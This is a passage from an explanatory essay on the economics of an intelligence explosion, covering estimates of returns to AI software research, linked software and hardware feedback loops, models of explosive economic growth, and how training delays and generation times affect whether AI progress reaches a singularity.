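All these estimates come from years in which AI companies were also buying far more compute. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute and relatively small ones when it trains with little. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress attributed to software may therefore have depended on growing compute. If it did, a fixed stock of chips would make r lower than the historical figure. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, holding that compute fixed cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. But the evidence is mixed on how far extra researchers can replace compute, including the evidence in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

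Other omissions, however, may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and leave out later training and the tools that companies build around a model, both of which have improved a great deal. Capability may also be worth more than the simple models imply. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one, a system that becomes exceptional adds more to research effort than its efficiency would suggest.

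The research equation was also developed for much smaller changes. Economists designed it for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but full automation could raise the number of AI researchers a thousandfold in a short time. With λ = 1.40, the equation implies that progress would then become about 16,000 times faster overnight. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to come before others. Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can contribute, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues avoid the overnight jump by starting their projection at today's pace, which makes it more believable but means that the starting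 pace doesn't come from the model.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of existing data would add little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover with each. The results would help separate the effects of software, data and compute, which have all grown together. But the experiments would still study human researchers or today's AI systems, working in far smaller numbers than the model assumes.

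### Linking software and hardware

Even if the software loop falls short of the threshold, AI progress could still accelerate, because hardware can improve too. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider two hardware loops alongside the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps produce more of them.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such linked loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Progress in one technology can speed up research in another, so an improvement may pass through several fields before it returns to the first. They worked out the conditions under which the whole network accelerates.

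Suppose, using invented numbers, that raising the level of software by 1% speeds up software progress by 0.9% and hardware progress by 0.2%. Raising the level of hardware by 1% speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. A technology's growth rate stays constant only if its progress speeds up by 1% for every 1% rise in its level. Software alone falls short of this by 0.1 percentage points and hardware alone by 0.2, so each one's growth rate would fall without help from the other.

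Together, software and hardware accelerate. If software rises by 3% and hardware by 2%, software progress speeds up by 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.3%, and hardware progress by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2%. In both cases, progress speeds up by a larger percentage than the technology's level rose, so both growth rates rise. Two technologies that each fall short alone accelerate together when the product of the two cross-effects (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06) exceeds the product of the two shortfalls (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

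In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors' condition for any number of linked technologies. They arrange the effects in a table, or matrix, with one row and one column for each technology. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In the example it is 1.1, the factor by which 3% became 3.3% and 2% became 2.2%. For the software loop alone it is 1 + ε, so the condition reduces to the familiar ε > 0.

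Estimates of r for software alone can therefore understate the chance that AI progress will accelerate. According to Chan and colleagues, fast enough automation in both software and hardware could in theory produce an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But the condition concerns the long run and cannot be used to date an explosion. A loop that runs through chip factories would also take much longer to complete than one that runs through software.

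### How large an explosion might be

Even if r is above 1, the explosion could be small, because progress may soon reach a limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates its size with a model that starts when AI systems can fully automate AI research. The main inputs are the initial jump in the pace of progress, r, the diminishing returns to more researchers working in parallel, and how far current software is from the best that is physically possible. Chan and colleagues' calculation includes neither the initial jump nor the final limit.

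Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that software progress will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one. A "year" of progress here means a year at recent rates, when companies were adding compute as well as improving software, so software improvements alone would have to produce as much progress as both did together.

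Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency triples each year while training compute grows four- to fivefold, for a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a gain of roughly 2,000- to 3,000-fold. Ten years is a gain of at least 60 billion-fold, which would be possible only if software were very far from its physical limits.

The gap between the two is a millionfold gain, about five or six years' worth at these rates. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this gain might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In Davidson and Houlden's illustration, 30,000 AI systems at the level of top human experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, become 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking 120 times as fast as people. The greater numbers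 and speed account for a factor of 4,000. The remaining factor of 250 would go toward greater capability, and nobody knows how much more capable it would make the researchers.

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Their odds are most useful for showing that they think a substantial but limited explosion is much more likely than an enormous one.

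### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Research is not fully automated today, so r alone cannot show whether AI progress is already speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for partly automated research. AI progress would accelerate, even with no growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs, if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is r. The second measures how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and the third measures how much more capable the systems become when software improves.

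They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set r at 1. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 6.5 index points, and they assume that the same increase in software efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration if each additional index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

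The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, scores 16 points below Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a newer Claude model had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They add that research as a whole gains less than the people doing it, since research also uses compute.

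The comparison between those two percentages is uncertain because r could be higher or lower than assumed. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues review, software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The lower estimate of the gain falls below both thresholds. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point.

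An average over sixteen points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it appears to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues go slightly further and think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold. Neither group has directly measured the most important number, the gain in research from one more point of capability. AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

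If the loop crosses the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose an AI system depends on two algorithms that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that algorithm's compute use to zero, the system's overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts".

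They also expect acceleration to appear first in narrow abilities. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as optimising code or proving theorems. The research loop depends only on the abilities that improve AI software, so it could accelerate while the abilities most businesses would pay for improve at an ordinary pace.

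## How faster AI progress would reach the wider economy

Better AI software raises output only when somebody uses it to produce goods and services, and most production also needs buildings, vehicles, electricity and people. Economists therefore study a second feedback loop, in which output pays for machines and the machines produce more output. This loop already runs in the leading economies, but output per person there has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. AI could speed up growth by removing the need for people to work alongside the machines.

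### Why investment alone doesn't speed up growth

Suppose a workshop has ten sewing machines and ten tailors. Ten more machines add little, because nobody is free to run them. For a whole economy with a fixed number of workers, a common formula is

output = B·K^α

where K is the stock of machines and other capital, B is the level of technology, and α is about one third. Doubling K raises output by only 26%, but twice as many machines wear out each year. If people reinvest a constant share of output, replacing worn-out machines eventually takes up all of it, and K stops growing.

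More workers would solve the problem, but while an economy can use higher output to build more machines, higher output no longer leads to more people now that birth rates have fallen. Lasting growth therefore depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek say this technology has improved by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. With this kind of progress, capital grows at the same rate as output, and workers keep a roughly constant share of income.

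### Machines that replace workers

If machines can do everything that workers do, doubling the machines doubles output, and α becomes 1. The stock of machines then follows

dK/dt = sBK

where s is the share of output that people reinvest and B is now simply output per machine. Measured in machines, B is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The growth rate is sB, minus the rate at which machines wear out. If a machine produces half its own cost each year and people reinvest a fifth of output, growth is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year before wear. The economy then doubles about every seven years. That is much faster than today, but it is still exponential growth.

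Doubling times shrink only if B also rises. If B improves by 2% a year, the growth rate in this example climbs from 10% to 20% after 35 years and to 40% after 70. Output then grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date, because the growth rate does too. A finite-time singularity requires B to improve at an increasing rate as output grows, which can happen when the machines also do research.

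People might respond to such rapid growth by saving less. But Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The return on investment rises with B, which keeps saving attractive.

Machines might also be able to build other machines while people are still needed to make consumer goods. In one version of this case, consumption grows α times as fast as the stock of machines. If α is one third and the stock grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies on one exact form of the production formula. In most of their other cases, workers' share of income falls towards zero, although wages may rise or fall.

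Machines could replace workers even without rapid AI progress. If a machine that does a worker's job can be built at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, buying the machine eventually becomes worthwhile. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not current data suggest it is close.

### Which assumptions lead to which kind of growth

When machines also do research, the outcome depends on α and on r, the returns to research effort, measured here for technology in general rather than for AI software. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that r is about 0.32 for the US economy, so research effort must grow almost ninefold (2^(1/r)) each time B doubles to keep technology growing at a constant rate.

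Over long periods, the stock of machines rises in proportion to output. Substituting this into the formula for output makes K proportional to B^(1/(1−α)), so each doubling of technology multiplies the machines available for research by 2^(1/(1−α)). Growth accelerates when this is more than the research requires, or when

α + r > 1

At today's α of one third, doubling technology would provide only 2.8 times as many machines, far short of nine. If α were 0.95, it would provide about a million times as many. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same condition and puts the threshold for α at 0.68. Automating production therefore matters even if research is as difficult as Bloom and colleagues found.

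Automating research alone has a smaller lasting effect. With r at one third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run growth rate of technology would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The temporary effect could be much larger. If AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The virtual researchers might also find ways to automate production, which would make the faster growth last.

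Even the temporary surge could be smaller than expected. If research consists largely of experiments that must be done one after another, extra researchers can raise the growth rate only up to a ceiling. The need for profit may also limit growth, because an inventor earns money from a better process only until somebody else improves on it. If improvements arrived ever faster, each would earn money for too short a time to repay its cost, so companies would do less research.

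Natural resources also affect the result. They receive less than 5% of income today, so Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines replace workers but land remains fixed, with capital's share of income, α, at 0.95. If technology improves by a steady 1% a year, output grows by 1% / (1 − α) a year, which is 1.5% when α is one third and 20% when α is 0.95. The fixed supply of land keeps the growth rate from rising forever, but the rate levels off at more than ten times the old one.

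A one-time gain can also make growth explosive for a while. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks and does them at almost no cost, so all the workers can move to the remaining 10%. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, output then rises a hundredfold, even though the remaining tasks limit the total. If people still do a quarter of tasks, and automated tasks are a weaker substitute for them, output rises only eightfold. The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold gain means growth of about 30% a year if it happens over 17 years, and 6% a year if it takes 80.

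| What machines take over | Other assumptions | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Some production tasks | The remaining tasks still need people | One-time gain in output |
| Research only | r of one third, growing population | Slightly faster steady growth after a temporary surge |
| All production | Technology stays constant, no scarce resources | Faster steady growth, at rate sB |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, land receives 5% of income | Much faster steady growth |
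| All production | Technology improves steadily, no scarce resources | Growth rate rises without limit, but no singularity |
| Production and research | α + r above 1 | Hyperbolic growth |

### How quickly machines could multiply

The growth law for machines also gives a minimum doubling time. If people reinvested all output and nothing wore out, the stock of machines would double in ln 2 / B years, or about 0.7 times the time a machine takes to produce output worth its own cost. If a robot factory took two years to produce the value of another factory, the number of factories could double in about 1.4 years at best. The actual doubling time would be longer because people consume some of the output and construction takes time.

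Erdil and Besiroglu use the cost of computing to estimate whether growth could exceed 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. They count a year only if output is 30% above its previous record, which excludes recoveries from a disaster. Their model has no technological progress at all. People invest part of output in ordinary capital and the rest in AI workers as productive as the average American worker. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

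cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

An AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 computing prices if it needed as much computation as a human brain, estimated at 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, reinvesting a fifth of output would be enough. Western countries have historically saved at about that rate, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation it takes to match a human brain. If it takes ten times as much as estimated, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to reinvest everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at that price. But the price of hardware has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

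The calculation also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each. By their formula, people would have to reinvest more than 80% of output if every AI worker needed one. Many jobs require no robot, and mass production should make robots cheaper. Still, for physical work, the price of the robot may matter more than the price of the computation.

In one model, construction delays of a few years reduce the growth rate only slightly. The fastest large-scale precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require about 30% a year, twice China's peak, but AI would help plan and build the factories.

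Land and energy limit how long such growth could continue. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that only 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio above 5,000. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, an economy growing by 30% a year would cover all habitable land in 16 years and use a thousand times today's energy in 26. These limits allow an enormous boom, but growth could not follow the equation for a century.

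Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth. They judge that regulation, scarce resources, slow automation and unreliable AI are each unlikely to prevent it. On regulation, they cite Britain's attempts between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed them. But obstacles that are each unlikely to stop a boom may be quite likely to stop it together, even though, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, some of them depend on the same assumptions. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson also considered stagnation plausible.

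Researchers at Epoch AI, including Erdil and Besiroglu, have since built GATE (2025), a model that combines AI development with the wider economy. Trammell and Korinek note that GATE and the scenario *AI 2027* both predict nearly complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, but caution that both rely on some speculative elements.

### Three scenarios for 2030

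*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030, a much shorter period. The institute is part of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work such as management, sales and office jobs. The three scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, and how much it improves productivity on each task.

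| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

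In the modest scenario, people use AI for 20% of 20%, or 4%, of tasks. Multiplying that by the gain per task (0.30 in logarithms) and by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of 0.7%. In the extreme scenario, the same calculation gives about 14%, which is 20 times as large, because the two 20% shares and the gain per task are each 2.5 to 3 times as large. Investment adds to the difference. In the extreme scenario, the higher return on capital leads to a capital stock 56% larger than without AI.

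The 15.4% therefore mostly reflects how fast a one-time gain arrives as companies automate more tasks each year. AI-assisted research contributes little, since the growth rate of new ideas rises only from 1.67% to 2.02% a year in the extreme scenario. Research still depends on physical work, which limits the increase. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a singularity under any settings. They think its estimate of the research effects is probably a lower bound. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, catastrophes, and the possibility that job losses depress demand.

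Korinek and colleagues do not attach probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults to estimate what AI would be able to do and how people would use it, then entered the answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The model calculated that growth rate, not the respondents, so it does not show that Americans expect an economic boom.

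### Why many economists expect less

The modest scenario's 1.6% gain in GDP is slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and of the same order as forecasts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Gains of this size follow if AI affects few tasks, saves only a little time on each and spreads slowly.

There is evidence for all three. Only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite. Firms that adopt it typically use it for few tasks. Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest productivity gains of roughly 35% to 57% on individual tasks, much smaller than the nearly fivefold gain that one study estimated from conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Even a large gain on a few tasks adds little to the whole economy.

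These forecasts also tend to leave out research. Trammell and Korinek cite Acemoglu's work as one of many analyses that focus on production, which economists understand better. Such a forecast can be right about the next few years but of little use for predicting what happens if AI takes over research or machines learn to build machines.

In an older survey that Davidson cites, every economic expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson notes that the organisers showed the experts growth figures for only the twentieth century and did not ask specifically about explosive growth or advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expect if past trends continue, but weaker evidence about whether AI could break those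 trends.

### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were starting to replace workers throughout the economy, some changes should appear in economic data before growth became explosive. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, he found that growth was not accelerating and that information technology was not taking over the capital stock. Owners of capital were receiving at most a slightly larger share of income, which other causes could easily explain. Capital and labour also remained complements, so more machines did not remove the need for workers.

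One of the two has extended the analysis to 2025 in unpublished work and reached the same conclusions. The supply chains for robots and computers also show little sign that machines have begun to build more machines without human labour.

The tests work best for gradual change. If AI first automates research inside a few companies, economic data might show almost nothing until new technologies began to replace workers elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek therefore argue that normal data cannot rule out a sudden change. This makes the hypothesis of a sudden change harder to test, and its supporters can't count the lack of warning signs as evidence for it. The modest and extreme scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model also look almost the same until 2027, so current figures are compatible with either.

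### A fast-growing sector that hardly shows in GDP

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how much AI the United States already produces. It treats the AI sector as a separate island that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to the mainland. The island's GDP is the value of those services, plus the computing that companies devote to developing new models, minus the imports. It grew by about 145% a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $102 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about equal to the US airline industry's revenue.

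Adjusted for falling prices, it grew about 2,600% a year. The price of AI text of a given quality fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Newer models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell only about 16-fold. Spending on running the models grew almost 2.5-fold a year, which at the lower effective price bought about 39 times as much output as the year before.

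Valued at 2023 prices, the AI sector's GDP in 2025 would be $31 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2024. Such figures are easy to misread, because nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use so much of it because it has become cheap, often for tasks that would not have been worth the old price.

The boom is hard to see largely because spending on AI is still small. Even after growing sixfold in two years, the sector amounted to less than 1% of US GDP. Most AI output is also used to produce something else. When a law firm uses AI to draft a contract, GDP includes the price of the legal service and does not count the AI separately, so if the contract costs the same as before, better AI adds nothing to measured output. National statisticians also adjust prices for quality cautiously, and even in fast-moving industries they rarely record price falls of more than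 20% to 30% a year.

As an upper limit, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured improvement in AI had reached final goods and services. They do not claim that it did. They measure quality with benchmark scores, which may not reflect economic value, and people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They also had to assume that companies divide their computing about equally between running models and developing new ones. The data support very rapid growth in AI production but are much weaker evidence of a hidden boom in the rest of the economy.

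Earlier worries that official statistics were missing a lot of growth mostly proved exaggerated. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They expect official statistics to register explosive growth if it happens. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be a larger exception, because computers and the internet mostly helped people work, whereas AI may replace them. AI services now compete mainly with cheaper versions of themselves, so their prices collapse. Once they compete with human workers across much of the economy, their prices might fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI production could start to appear in GDP quite abruptly.

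## What delay and chance do to the growth curve

In the basic growth law, every improvement in AI software speeds up research immediately. In practice, researchers find a better design, the company trains a new model with it, and only then can the new model help with the next round of research. This delay can remove the singularity altogether. The law also gives an exact date for the singularity, but nobody knows in advance when the next good idea will come, so allowing for chance turns that date into a range of dates.

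### Improvement in rounds

If AI improves in rounds, its capability rises in steps instead of along a smooth curve. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker amplifies what the microphone picks up, and the louder sound takes time to travel back to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second. A smooth curve describes steps that short well enough, but a round of AI research can take months or years.

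Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that A, the level of AI software or capability, has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. A can reach infinity by some date only if the loop completes infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite sum. Even then, A could level off and stay finite. Larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. If every round took a year and squared A, for example, A would still be finite at the end of every year.

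The speed explosion in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) meets both conditions, since its rounds of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years, and computing speed doubles in each. In 1999 and 2003 the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that speed doesn't need to double every time. If the first round takes two years and the machines that carry out round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 2 years, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. That sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Moravec found that speed has to grow only slightly faster than n for the sum to be finite.

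Faster chips have required more and more researchers and money, and factories need time to switch to a new design. Solomonoff's and Moravec's models leave out both obstacles.

Whether a process ever reaches infinity is also a poor guide to how fast it grows at first. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, A never becomes infinite. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The lengths of these rounds have a finite sum, so A becomes infinite (a singularity) after about 101 years. A year before that, A has risen only from 1 to about 460. Over the next decade, the first process would be much more worrying, even though it has no singularity.

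### Shrinking doubling times without a singularity

Under the basic growth law, doubling times that shrink always lead to a singularity, because each is a fixed fraction of the one before. That is a feature of this particular equation. A different one is

dA/dt = cA ln A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c ln A, which rises with A, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A only adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under the basic law it multiplies that rate by a fixed factor.

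The solution squares A at regular intervals. If A takes 8 years to go from 2 to 4, it reaches 16 after 16 years, 256 after 24 and 65,536 after 32. The first doubling takes 8 years, the next 4.7, then 3.3 and 2.6. The nth doubling time is roughly proportional to 1/n, and such times add up to an infinite total, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. Hyperbolic growth with ε = 1 and the same first doubling would reach infinity after 16 years, when A in this equation is only 8 times its starting level.

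Ord considers this equation plausible if A stands for the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they benefit from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form in 2003 because it avoids infinity, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. If improvement were continuous, growth would rarely accelerate without reaching infinity, since raising ln A to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. But when each round of improvement takes some minimum time, accelerating growth never reaches infinity.

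Ord illustrates this with a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Its doubling time falls from 7.3 months to 2.6. If the pattern continues, the measure doubles in the tenth month alone and grows about 310-fold over the first year. But the monthly growth rate rises by only ten percentage points each month, so it is finite in every month and there is no singularity.

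On a hyperbola, by contrast, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so a rate that doubled from 10% to 20% in one month would become infinite a month later. A rate of 30% in the third month would be far too low to fit. Real data are rarely this clean, and Ord warns that no finite stretch of data can prove or rule out a singularity, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at levels of A that nobody has reached yet. He still counts accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how fast and how far generation times can fall.

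### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some ways of improving AI are very slow. Replacing the technology that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades, and a better method of pre-training takes months. An AI system needs only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools and organises its work. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out if the model never changed.

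Suppose that every round doubles A, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 30% less time than the one before. All the rounds together then take 12 / 0.3 = 40 months. Now suppose that no round can take less than one month:

| Round | Length without a floor (months) | Length with a one-month floor (months) | Months since the start, with the floor | Level of A, relative to the start |
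|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2 |
| 3rd | 5.9 | 5.9 | 26.3 | 8 |
| 5th | 2.9 | 2.9 | 33.3 | 32 |
| 7th | 1.4 | 1.4 | 36.7 | 128 |
| 8th | 0.99 | 1.0 | 37.7 | 256 |
| 10th | 0.48 | 1.0 | 39.7 | 1,024 |
| 12th | 0.24 | 1.0 | 41.7 | 4,096 |

The two paths are identical for seven rounds, or about 37 months. After that, the path with the floor grows exponentially, doubling every month. At month 40, when the other path reaches infinity, A on the path with the floor is about a thousand times its starting level and still doubling monthly.

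The floor has little effect on when the acceleration ends but a large effect on how fast A grows afterwards. If a round could take as little as a week, the acceleration would last until about month 39 instead of month 37. From then on, A would double every week instead of every month. Over a year, it would grow by a factor of 4,096 with the one-month floor and about 4.5 quadrillion with the one-week floor.

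Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. While humans do all the research, A grows exponentially at a familiar pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The acceleration weakens as generation times near their floor, so a hyperbola would fit only part of the super-exponential phase.

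The ceiling may be well below the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible neural network might be less capable than another design with the same computing power, and training data may be missing for skills that people find hard to put into words. If A hits such a ceiling before generation times reach their minimum, the fast exponential phase may never occur.

None of this makes the growth safe or manageable. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, and every year would then bring a decade of progress.

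### Whether retraining sets a floor

Training time is the most obvious candidate for a floor on generation time, because developers usually train each new generation of models from scratch. A leading model took about three months to train in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson. If training always took at least that long, each generation would too.

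Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that companies could get around training delays by using the savings from better algorithms to finish training sooner, rather than to train a more capable model.

Forethought's note estimates how much training time would slow the acceleration. Davidson's rough central estimate is that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of 0.2. After those five doublings, researchers find improvements twice as fast, but training takes as long as before. One more doubling of efficiency lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computation and in half the time. The whole cycle therefore becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, which lowers the feedback exponent to about 0.17 and makes the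 acceleration take about 20% longer.

Retraining matters more when the acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software would double the pace without retraining, two doublings would be needed with it. The feedback exponent would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the time to the singularity would rise by about 70%. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the same correction lowers the exponent ε from 0.39 to 0.28 and delays the singularity from 19 months to about 25.

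Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models in which full automation arrives suddenly, when a training run still takes 100 days. In these models, retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long. With parameters close to his central estimate, it raises the time to infinity from 8 months to 27, or to only 16 if training runs have already shrunk to 30 days. The effect is larger than in the first calculation because companies have no time to shorten their training runs gradually.

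Forethought labels the note as rough research. The spreadsheets also don't test the objection in its strongest form, because they describe a single model in continuous training, which benefits from better algorithms along the way. But they leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running an existing model, which could allow a faster explosion.

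Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that no further improvement can lower. Davidson also expects some limit to end the acceleration before infinity, so the two views are compatible. The effect of a minimum depends on how low it is. On Davidson's central estimate, training time halves once for every six doublings of software. The 2,000- to 3,000-fold gain that would amount to three years of recent AI progress would shorten a three-month training run to about three and a half weeks. Reaching one day would take about 39 doublings, a gain of more than 500 billion-fold, and software might hit its own limits first. A one-day minimum would therefore hardly matter, while a one-month minimum would stop training time from falling after nine or ten doublings. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, both for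 pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Fixed delays and diverted effort

Li and colleagues study delay with a smooth equation. In their model, an improvement adds to the AI research workforce only once the company deploys it, after a fixed delay, but the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the newest software. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity, whatever the returns to research effort.

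The reason is similar to the one behind Ord's theorem. For the next D months, the workforce can consist only of systems the company has already developed. A finite workforce makes finite progress in that time, so A is still finite when the D months end, and the same argument applies to the following D months.

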